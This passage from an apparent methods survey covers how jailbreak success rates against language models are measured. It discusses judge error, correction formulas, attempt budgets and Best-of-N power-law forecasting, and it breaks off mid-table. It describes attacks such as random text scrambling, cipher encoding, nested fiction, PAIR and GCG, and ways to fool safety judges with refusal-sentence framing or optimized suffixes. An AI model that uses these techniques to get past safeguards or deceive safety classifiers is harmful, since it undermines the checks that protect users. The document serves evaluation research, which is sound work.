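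Part of the gap could come from differences in which answers were judged. Translation produced four answers per request. The lookup counted a success if any of the four lacked a refusal phrase, the classifier was applied to one answer picked by a separate scoring model, and the rubric's result was the highest of the four scores. Taking the highest score should have raised translation's success rate under the rubric, yet the rate was still 2.7%.

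DeepInception, which asks for a science-fiction story with several layers, produced only one answer per request, so selection among answers can't explain why the classifier counted no successes and the rubric counted 37.3%. The classifier may miss harmful content inside a story, or the rubric may count fiction as a success too readily. Without human labels for these answers, we can't tell which. The result does show that a classifier doesn't always count more successes than a rubric.

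The rubric's figures aren't a reference standard either. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy as a judge, and the same model wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a separate judge for the final verdict because an attack can learn to fool its scorer.

### How often judges are wrong

Researchers need human labels to measure how often a judge errs. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared the verdicts of HarmBench's classifier and three small language models with the majority label from three people on each of 596 answers. Precision is the share of the answers a judge marked as successes that the human majority also labelled successes. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of the human-labelled successes that the judge also marked as successes.

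| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate | Verdicts flipped by framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 100% |

People counted about 45% of the answers as successes, so Gao's other figures imply that the classifier would have overstated the rate somewhat and that the smallest language model would have missed nearly all the successes.

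HarmBench's developers had used these same 596 answers to validate their classifier, and Gao gave the language models a short prompt without tuning it, so the results don't show that classifiers are generally better judges than language models. Larger models with better instructions do well in other tests. In Wan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with written criteria matched the human labels most closely.

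Classifiers also perform worse on the output of attacks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a current safety classifier found over 90% of real successes on two sets of adversarial prompts, but roughly four in ten of the responses it counted as successes were false positives (a precision of about 0.6).

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four commonly used judges were, on average, only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

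The sample was unusually hard, however. To save effort, the researchers had people label only answers that another automated judge had already accepted. This removed most plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. The result therefore shows that judges are poor at checking each other's successes, and their accuracy over all answers would be higher. But apparent successes are what make up an attack success rate, and by the paper's counts people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.)

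These errors can change which attack looks best. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward. This happened because Best-of-N makes many attempts, and the judge can make a mistake on each one. They also found that answers did not become consistently more harmful as the attacks progressed, even for an attack that used a judge's verdicts to guide its search.

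### Changing the verdict without changing the answer

The last column of Gao's table shows how easily some judges are misled. Gao took answers that each judge had correctly counted as harmful, left the harmful text unchanged, and added harmless framing. One version began with a refusal sentence, another added friendly remarks before and after, and others presented the text as educational material or as dialogue from a novel. For the judges that were language models, at least one of these additions changed the verdict on 57% to 100% of answers, though two of those rates come from only 47 and 16 answers. The refusal sentence alone changed the verdict on 39% to 88%.

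HarmBench's classifier withstood the framing, but a search with white-box access could fool it. Gao used GCG to search for a 20-token suffix that would make the classifier reject a harmful answer. The search succeeded on 21 of 30 answers, even though it was limited to 50 steps. Two people then checked 80 answers whose verdicts had flipped in these experiments and, after resolving five disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful. In two of those disagreements, the refusal sentence had fooled one of the people too.

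The style of a model's answers can distort a measurement even when no one is trying to fool the judge. A model that habitually apologises before complying, for example, will look safer than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points.

The measured success rate also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judging prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and gave them to the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For one fixed set of answers from DeepSeek V3, the measured harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, whose rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied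 by more than 5.4. This is plausible, since it's debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. GPT-4.1's overall rate varied by only 2.1 points.

Writing a better definition into the judge's prompt may not change its verdicts enough. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the prompt defined safety differently from the way they had learned it in training. A tester with an unusual policy should therefore check that the judge applies it.

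### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often the judge errs, simple arithmetic can remove the average effect. Let a be the true success rate. A share a of the answers are real successes, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them (the true-positive rate). The remaining share, 1 − a, are failures, and the judge wrongly accepts a fraction FPR of those (the false-positive rate). Adding the two gives

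expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make them look different. Suppose the true rate is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On model A's answers, its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16. On model B's, they are 0.90 and 0.30. The expected rates are

- model A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%
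- model B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%.

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, which are mostly missed successes on A and mostly failures counted as successes on B.

Wan and colleagues found that the choice of automated judge changed which model looked safer against GCG attacks. Human labels gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it missed Llama 3's answers to misinformation requests. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons.

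Solving the formula for a gives the correction:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 labels the responses to 30% of 200 requests as successes. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 25%. The usual 95% margin of error on the measured rate is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), about 6.3 points, and dividing by 0.80 widens it to about 8 points.

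That margin assumes that the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice they come from a limited number of human labels, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. With n requests, n₀ human-labelled failures and n₁ human-labelled successes, and writing m for the measured rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

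[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

With 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, the margin in the example grows from 8 points to about 10. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about the FPR, because three quarters of the answers are failures. Labelling three failures for every success instead would make the margin slightly smaller.

Judge errors distort low success rates most. With the same error rates as above, a model with a true success rate of 1% would have a measured rate of about 10.8%, and nearly all of the counted successes would be false positives. A developer who cut the true rate from 2% to 1% would see the measured rate fall by less than one percentage point.

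Some researchers use a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. Gao recommends reporting the result alongside the raw rate. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed, so it can't correct for the low recall of the language-model judges in Gao's test. Precision also depends on how common successes are. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a precision of 90% when half of the answers are real successes, but only 32% when one in twenty is.

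*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines a weakness of the full correction. The divisor, TPR − FPR, is small for a poor judge, so dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the estimates. Using error rates measured on another model is especially risky. In the example of models A and B, a tester who measured the judge's errors on A and applied them to B would compute (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 60%. Fiedler found a real comparison, on graded biology questions, in which using another model's error rates gave a confident result in favour of the worse model.

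The error rates of HarmBench's classifier vary widely from one test to another. It found 97% of the real successes in Gao's data, but only 27 of 48 in Wan and colleagues'. Its false-positive rate was about 16% in Gao's data, under 1% in Wan and colleagues', and 26.8% in Chao and colleagues' test, which included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some of the variation arises because the human labellers applied different standards. A tester should therefore label a sample of answers from each model and each attack in the comparison.

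### Compliance and harm

Correction brings a success rate closer to what the human labellers would have found, so the corrected rate depends on what they were asked. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to judge whether the model was trying to comply, and malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. Souly and colleagues asked how useful the answer would be. Fluent but wrong instructions count as a success by the first standard, but should count as a failure by the second if the labeller notices the mistake.

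Wan and colleagues distinguish *instruction compliance*, whether the model did what the request asked, from *harmful consequence*, whether the output could cause harm. Their labelling rule used both. For requests about weapons or hacking, an answer that gave steps counted as a success even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the story had to be believable enough to do harm.

The right standard for success depends on the kind of harm. A threatening message can cause harm even if nothing in it is true, while instructions for a dangerous procedure help only if they are correct. The StrongREJECT score measures correctness only indirectly, since an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong.

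### Empty jailbreaks and the jailbreak tax

An "empty" jailbreak gets past the model's refusal but produces nothing useful. Souly and colleagues became interested in the problem when they tried to reproduce a published attack on GPT-4 that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a claimed success rate of 43%. The original paper showed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. In the reproduction, the full answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

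Attacks may make models less capable as well as less likely to refuse. To separate ability from willingness, one study tested 37 attacks in two settings where refusal was not an issue. It used the attacks to alter harmful requests, which it sent to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, and harmless exam questions, which it sent to GPT-4o. In both settings, the attacks that were best at overcoming refusals in aligned models tended to produce worse answers.

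Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, attacked them, and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

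Accuracy when jailbroken covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, it solved only about 8% of the problems it answered, a relative loss of 91%. Some of this loss may arise because PAIR rewrites the prompt and can garble the question. Other attacks, such as showing the model many examples of forbidden questions with answers, barely reduced its accuracy, so overcoming a refusal does not inevitably cause such a loss.

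An attack's success rate did not predict how much it lowered the accuracy of the model's answers (the "jailbreak tax"). Accuracy also fell when the refusals came from a model's real safety training. Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and a similar attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but attacks in this test lowered accuracy by up to 26% compared with problems reworded to be about harmless subjects such as unicorns.

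Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's models, using science questions that mostly concerned biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, with its reasoning setting at maximum, lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and weaker models often failed to decode the question, while stronger models could decode it and only had to reason through the answer.

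The difference from the 2025 result probably comes from the attacks as well as the models. Most of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks came from experienced testers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. One automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded Anthropic's deployed safety classifiers on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%.

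The jailbreaks still reduced performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of them reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. The main results come from multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than carrying out a harmful project. Even so, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to rely on degraded answers when arguing that a frontier model is safe to release.

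## Counting attempts and comparing attacks fairly

Many attacks produce several answers to each request. A judge evaluates each answer separately, and one harmful answer is usually enough for the request to count as a success. The number of answers can therefore change an attack success rate as much as the choice of judge.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is

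1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt, 39% for 50 attempts and 63% for 100. If request i has its own per-attempt success probability p_i, the expected rate over n requests is the average

expected ASR@K = (1/n) × Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^K].

Three sets of 100 requests can have the same single-attempt rate and very different rates after 100 attempts:

| Per-attempt success probabilities | ASR@1 | ASR@100 |
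|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every request | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1 on ten requests, 0 on the rest | 1% | 10% |
| 1 on one request, 0 on the rest | 1% | 1% |

For a given average success probability, ASR@K is highest when all requests are equally difficult. Putting that average into the simple formula therefore overestimates ASR@K whenever difficulty varies.

The probability that an attempt succeeds varies a great deal between requests. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, repeatedly sent 100 unaltered HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Within 50 attempts, 46% of the requests had succeeded at least once. If all the requests had been equally difficult, each attempt would have had about a 1.2% chance of success, and practically every request would have succeeded within 1,000 attempts, but only 65% did.

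The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. That is reasonable for random draws from the same prompt, but not for an attack that revises its prompt after each failure. At temperature 0, repeating a prompt gives the same answer.

### 392 answers against one

Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies only sampling settings such as temperature. The paper that introduced it reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

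Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures reflected different numbers of attempts per request. Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge evaluated only that answer. GCG ran for 500 steps and then produced a single answer. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance per attempt yields at least one success 98% of the time. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, for example by drawing one answer from each of 392 suffixes it passes through during its search.

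They then reran the experiment with 49 answers per request under every setting. On the 13B model, the single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. The rate for at least one success in 49 attempts, however, climbed as the temperature rose. Raising the temperature had lowered the success probability of many requests while lifting others slightly above zero. The average barely moved, but more requests now had some chance of succeeding, and 49 attempts were enough to turn many of those small chances into successes. So most of the attack's apparent strength came from combining random settings with many draws. (On the 7B model the single-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings may have mattered more there.)

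### Repeating the plain request

An attack that gets many attempts should be compared with the plain request given the same number of attempts. Chu and colleagues' comparison allowed some attacks about 50 attempts per question but gave the unaltered questions only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 questions, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

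The 0.83 probably overstates what repetition achieves, because many of the 160 questions were not clearly harmful. The temperature is another reason to doubt the figure. Beyer and colleagues, using a judge based on StrongREJECT, found that the success rate of plain requests on Llama 3.1 8B peaked at a temperature of about 1.0 and then fell sharply as the answers became incoherent. Chouldechova and colleagues instead used the classifier released with Generation Exploitation, which may have counted some incoherent text as successes. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, that classifier seems to have counted answers that merely translated the request.

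Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more plainly harmful requests and a more ordinary temperature. They sent each of 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one attempt per request, the baseline rate had been zero under all three of their judging methods. With 100 attempts, it was 100% under the refusal-word lookup, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT rubric.

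They suggest that alignment training may amount to "probabilistic suppression", which makes harmful answers rare without ruling them out. This fits the zero baseline, since a success probability of only 0.7% per attempt gives a request an even chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. But they present it as a hypothesis, because drawing more answers also produces more incoherent ones, and some of these repeat enough words from the request that a judge wrongly counts them as successes. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. This is close to the rubric's 50%, which suggests that most successes under the rubric were real.

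### How judge errors accumulate

A judge that sees many answers to a request has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts a harmless answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of K harmless answers is

1 − (1 − f)^K.

A judge with a 2% false-positive rate would flag about 87% of requests after 100 harmless answers to each. A rate of 0.7% would produce the rubric's 50% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment without any real successes, so their manual reading is important, though informal.

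Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A judge that misreads one answer to a request will probably misread similar answers to it, so the errors fall on fewer requests and the total is lower than the formula predicts. A tester can't simply assume this, though. The relevant error rates are those of the whole procedure, including any step that selects the most harmful-looking answer, and testing the judge on single answers doesn't measure them.

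People can often check the apparent successes by hand. With 200 requests and 100 answers to each, a judge with a 2% false-positive rate would wrongly flag only about 400 of the 20,000 answers. For each request, people can read the flagged answers until they find a real success or have read them all.

### Matching the number of attempts

Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on Vicuna, DeepInception (nested fiction) produced one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests under the rubric. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request could produce up to 25 answers, in five searches with separate starting points, and succeeded on 64%. When both attacks were limited to five answers, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. It's unclear how much of the change came from the number of answers, because the rewording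 attack also went from five starting points to one.

Comparing attacks at a single matched budget is not enough, because some succeed early and others improve slowly. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 black-box attacks, measuring budget as the number of answers each used from the target model, including refusals, blocked answers and any warm-up queries. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five answers per request (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N was ahead after 100 (96.0% to 91.5%). On GPT-4o, TAP was still well ahead after 100 (85.0% to 54.5%).

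PAIR's position changed even more. Averaged over five models, it ranked last of eight attacks with one answer per request, third with five and sixth with 100. The paper therefore recommends publishing the whole curve of success against budget. Its own curves rely on a single judge, Llama Guard 4, and some of the gains toward 100 answers may be accumulated false positives.

The number of answers drawn per request can also change how models rank. Beyer and colleagues found that with one answer per request, GCG succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers, the rates were 87% and 79%. Gemma refused more often on a single try, but more of its requests had at least a small chance of a harmful answer.

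If a study saves every verdict, readers can match budgets afterwards. Suppose m independent answers to the same prompt include c successes. The chance that K of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(m − c, K) / C(m, K),

where C(m, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from m. With two successes among 50 answers, for example, this gives 4% for one attempt and 19% for five. Averaging over requests gives an estimate of ASR@K for any K up to m. Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies rarely record results in enough detail for such corrections.

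### Counting queries or computation

Attacks that use the same number of answers from the target can require different amounts of effort. He and colleagues also counted calls to the attacker's own language model. To succeed on 60% of JailbreakBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in a scenario, needed one answer from the target but about 17 calls to the attacker's model. PAIR needed up to 13 answers from the target and about seven calls to the attacker's model. The better choice depends on whether the attacker is short of computing power or worried that the provider will close their account.

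Computation offers a common scale. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate it from the size of each model and the length of the text, using the approximation

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

for each run of a model, and about twice as much for computing gradients. They measured how much computation each attack used per request, on average, by the time it had succeeded on half of the HarmBench requests. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the figures in trillions of operations were:

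| Attack | Computation to reach 50% success |
|---|---|
| GCG | 399.7 |
| PAIR | 38.9 |
| Templates, such as role-play or Base64 | 22.8 |

GCG takes a lot of compute because each of its steps in this comparison ran the model on 128 candidate prompts. Each attack ran for at most ten steps, whereas GCG normally runs for 500, so the comparison covers only the early part of its search.

According to He and colleagues, outsiders can't calculate the computation used by closed models, and a single total hides limits on particular resources. Measuring attacks by computation can also make large models look more robust than they are, because each run takes more of it. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate with GCG rose 20-fold between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters,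 so most of that increase comes from running it. GCG's success rate after ten steps also fell from 99% to 73%, which is better evidence of greater resistance. Beyer and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing computation by the number of parameters when they compare models.

Their accounting also shows that testing GCG with only one answer is wasteful. With the usual settings, generating that answer takes less than 0.01% of the attack's computation, and a single search step takes as much computation as generating about 92 answers. Generating 50 answers raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 37% to 79% with almost no extra computation.

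Beyer and colleagues also checked whether the prompts improved during each attack. Of the five attacks they tested, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved on their starting prompts. For the others, much of the benefit of a long search may come from the extra draws, although AutoDAN starts from hand-written templates that leave little room for improvement on some models.

### One attack, many settings

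Most attacks have settings to choose, such as the instructions for the attacking model or the number of rounds of refinement. Researchers often publish the result for the best setting they tried. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. Variant Sensitivity shows how far the best setting is above the average one:

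Variant Sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the fraction of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. It has the same formula as the adaptive ASR, with settings in place of attacks.

The best ASR is the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds using the same setting for all of them, while Union Coverage is the share when the attacker can try every setting on each request.

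Maple and colleagues used 100 HarmBench requests to test nine settings of PAIR and 36 of bijection learning, in which the attacker teaches the model a letter-substitution code through examples and then asks the harmful question in that code.

| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
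| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The best setting alone gives an incomplete picture, but both new measures depend on which settings the researchers include. Adding settings that never work lowers the mean and so raises Variant Sensitivity, while adding any setting can raise Union Coverage but never lower it. In the bijection test on Mistral, 15 of the 36 settings had a success rate of zero.

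Union Coverage also gives the attacker more attempts, and the study has no baseline that gives a single setting the same number. Maple and colleagues conclude that PAIR's three instruction templates are complementary, meaning they work on different requests. With one round of refinement on Mistral, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and together they covered 48%. Three statistically independent attempts with those success rates would cover 49%. So the result doesn't show that the templates complement each other any more than independent attempts would, and repeating one template three times might have done about as well.

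By the bijection paper's definition, the best setting on all three models left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not encoded. On Mistral, the six settings of this kind alone covered 95% of the requests. Without a baseline success rate for the plain requests, it's unclear how much the encoding contributed.

### Sampling error and zero successes

A test with 200 requests and 100 attempts on each produces 20,000 answers, but it doesn't have the precision of 20,000 independent observations. Answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together, and the tester wants to generalise to other requests. The margin of error should therefore come from the variation between requests. He and colleagues estimate it with a method called the bootstrap:

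1. Draw 200 requests at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate every attack's success rate on this new list, using the saved results.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. For each rate, discard the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the values. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

Using the same list for every attack in step 2 also lets the tester calculate an interval for the difference between two attacks, which is more informative than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

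The reliability of the earlier comparisons depends on the size of the test. If TAP's and Best-of-N's results came from separate samples of 200 requests, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 10 percentage points after five answers and about 5 points after 100. TAP's 17-point lead after five answers is well outside that margin, but Best-of-N's 4.5-point lead after 100 is not.

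These intervals only cover variation from the choice of requests. He et al. point out that their intervals leave out variation from rerunning a randomized attack, drawing new answers, and disagreement between judges. Ehghaghi et al. ran every attack with ten different random seeds, which captures some of this variation.

The bootstrap is no use when an attack never succeeds, because every resampled list also has a success rate of zero. The tester can instead ask how high the true rate could be without making such a result too surprising. If the true single-attempt rate is q, the chance of no success on 200 randomly chosen requests is (1 − q)^200. Setting this equal to 5% gives

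q = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

Zero successes on 200 requests are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as about 1.5%. When no request succeeds, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests. With only 50 requests the limit is about 6%, so the zero baseline that Nguyen and colleagues measured for Llama 2 is consistent with the successes that appeared on repetition.

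Even 1.5% may not be a small risk. If every request had a 1.5% chance per attempt, 78% would succeed within 100 attempts. The limit also applies only to the attack the tester ran, with the same settings and judge. A different attack could succeed on most of the same 200 requests.

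## Forecasting success over many attempts and many users

A tester who can make only 100 attempts per request may need to know how likely an attacker is to succeed with 10,000. A company with millions of users cannot test as many requests before release as its model will receive afterwards. Both have to forecast from a small test, and most methods for this developed from one simple attack.

### Ten thousand versions of a request

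*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) introduced an attack that makes random changes to a request until one version gets a harmful answer. For text, it scrambles the letters within words, capitalises letters at random and alters some characters. For models that accept images, it draws the request as text in varying fonts, sizes, colours and positions. For models that accept speech, it varies the speed, pitch, volume and background noise of a recording. Each version is generated at random, without using the results of earlier attempts.

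The researchers tested 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 text versions of each. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people then read every answer it flagged. Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models at the time. Sending each plain request once succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Claude and none to Gemini.

Randomly changing the text worked much better than repeating it unaltered. For the strongest model from each of three companies, sending 500 altered versions had a success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of sending the original 500 times. But no particular change seems to matter much. When the researchers sent a successful version again, it got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

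Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, −log(ASR@N) against N is a straight line. Their two published rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how the law works. The rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.89 to 0.25, using natural logarithms. That is a fall by a factor of 3.6 for 100 times as many attempts, which gives b ≈ 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9, and the law implies a rate of about 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000.

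Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, the law predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Forecasts up to 7,200 attempts had average errors of 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final attack success rate.

### Why a power law appears

The power law is surprising at first because no single request follows one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of K failures in a row is (1 − p)^K, which falls exponentially and so eventually much faster than any power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the failure curve for each request in the Best-of-N data was exponential, but the average over requests followed a power law for most models.

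The explanation lies in how much the requests differ. After K attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/K have succeeded at least once, and most with p well below 1/K have not. The share of requests still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/K. If that share shrinks in proportion to (1/K)^b, the average follows a power law with exponent b. (When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the unbroken share, so the law has the same form for both.)

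Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of the success probabilities p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, and that the converse holds under mild conditions. With b = 0.3, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so many requests are very resistant, and making ten times as many attempts only halves the number still unbroken.

Their account also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, on which the success rate rose faster than a power law. In the data they analysed, every request to that model succeeded at least once within the budget, so no group of extremely resistant requests slowed the rise.

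None of this explains why requests differ in this particular way. A different spread would produce a different curve, so a forecaster has reason to estimate the spread instead of fitting a straight line to the success rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with the straight line. Ordinary regression ignores that the points on the curve are not independent, because they all come from the same answers, and that some are much less certain than others. The early part of a curve can also be steeper or flatter than the later part, and a small test covers only the early part.

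The researchers also suggest giving more attempts to the requests that have resisted so far. After 1,000 attempts, it makes almost no difference whether an easy request succeeds on 25% or 75% of attempts, but it matters a lot whether a hard one succeeds on 0.1% or 0.01%. In simulations, this helped most when a few very hard requests were mixed with many easy ones. On real data, they had difficulty separating the benefit from that of their improved fitting method.

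### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit the spread in the same way as Kazdan and colleagues and turn the forecast into a short formula. Their method, called SABER, works as follows:

1. Make n attempts on each request and count the successes, k.
2. Assume that the per-attempt success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The parameter α sets its shape near zero and β its shape near one.
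3. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Under the assumption in step 2, the probability of k successes in n attempts is C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β), where B is a standard function called the beta function.
4. Use α to extend the measured success rate to a larger number of attempts.

Estimating each request's success probability as k/n is simpler, but unreliable for resistant requests. If a request never succeeds in 100 attempts, k/n is zero, so the forecast is that it will never succeed, although its true success probability could be as high as 3%. If a request succeeds even once, k/n is at least 0.01, which makes success within 1,000 attempts practically certain. The simple method therefore predicts that the share of requests that succeed at least once will be almost the same after 1,000 attempts as it was after 100.

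Under the Beta distribution, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is approximately a constant times N^(−α). Dividing the share at N by the share at n removes the constant and gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of requests within 100 attempts, and the fitted α is 0.3. Since (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.50, about half of the 60% of requests still unbroken after 100 attempts should remain unbroken after 1,000. The forecast success rate is therefore 1 − 0.60 × 0.50, or about 70%. For 10,000 attempts it is about 85%. An α of 0.25 or 0.35 would have given 66% or 73% for 1,000 attempts, so an error of 0.05 in α changes this tenfold extrapolation by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

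Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models with two judges, using 100 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests to forecast the success rate after 1,000. The attacks were the random text changes from Best-of-N, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes (ADV-LLM) and a reasoning model trained to rewrite requests (Jailbreak-R1). With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the results were:

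| Attack and model | Simple method | SABER | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
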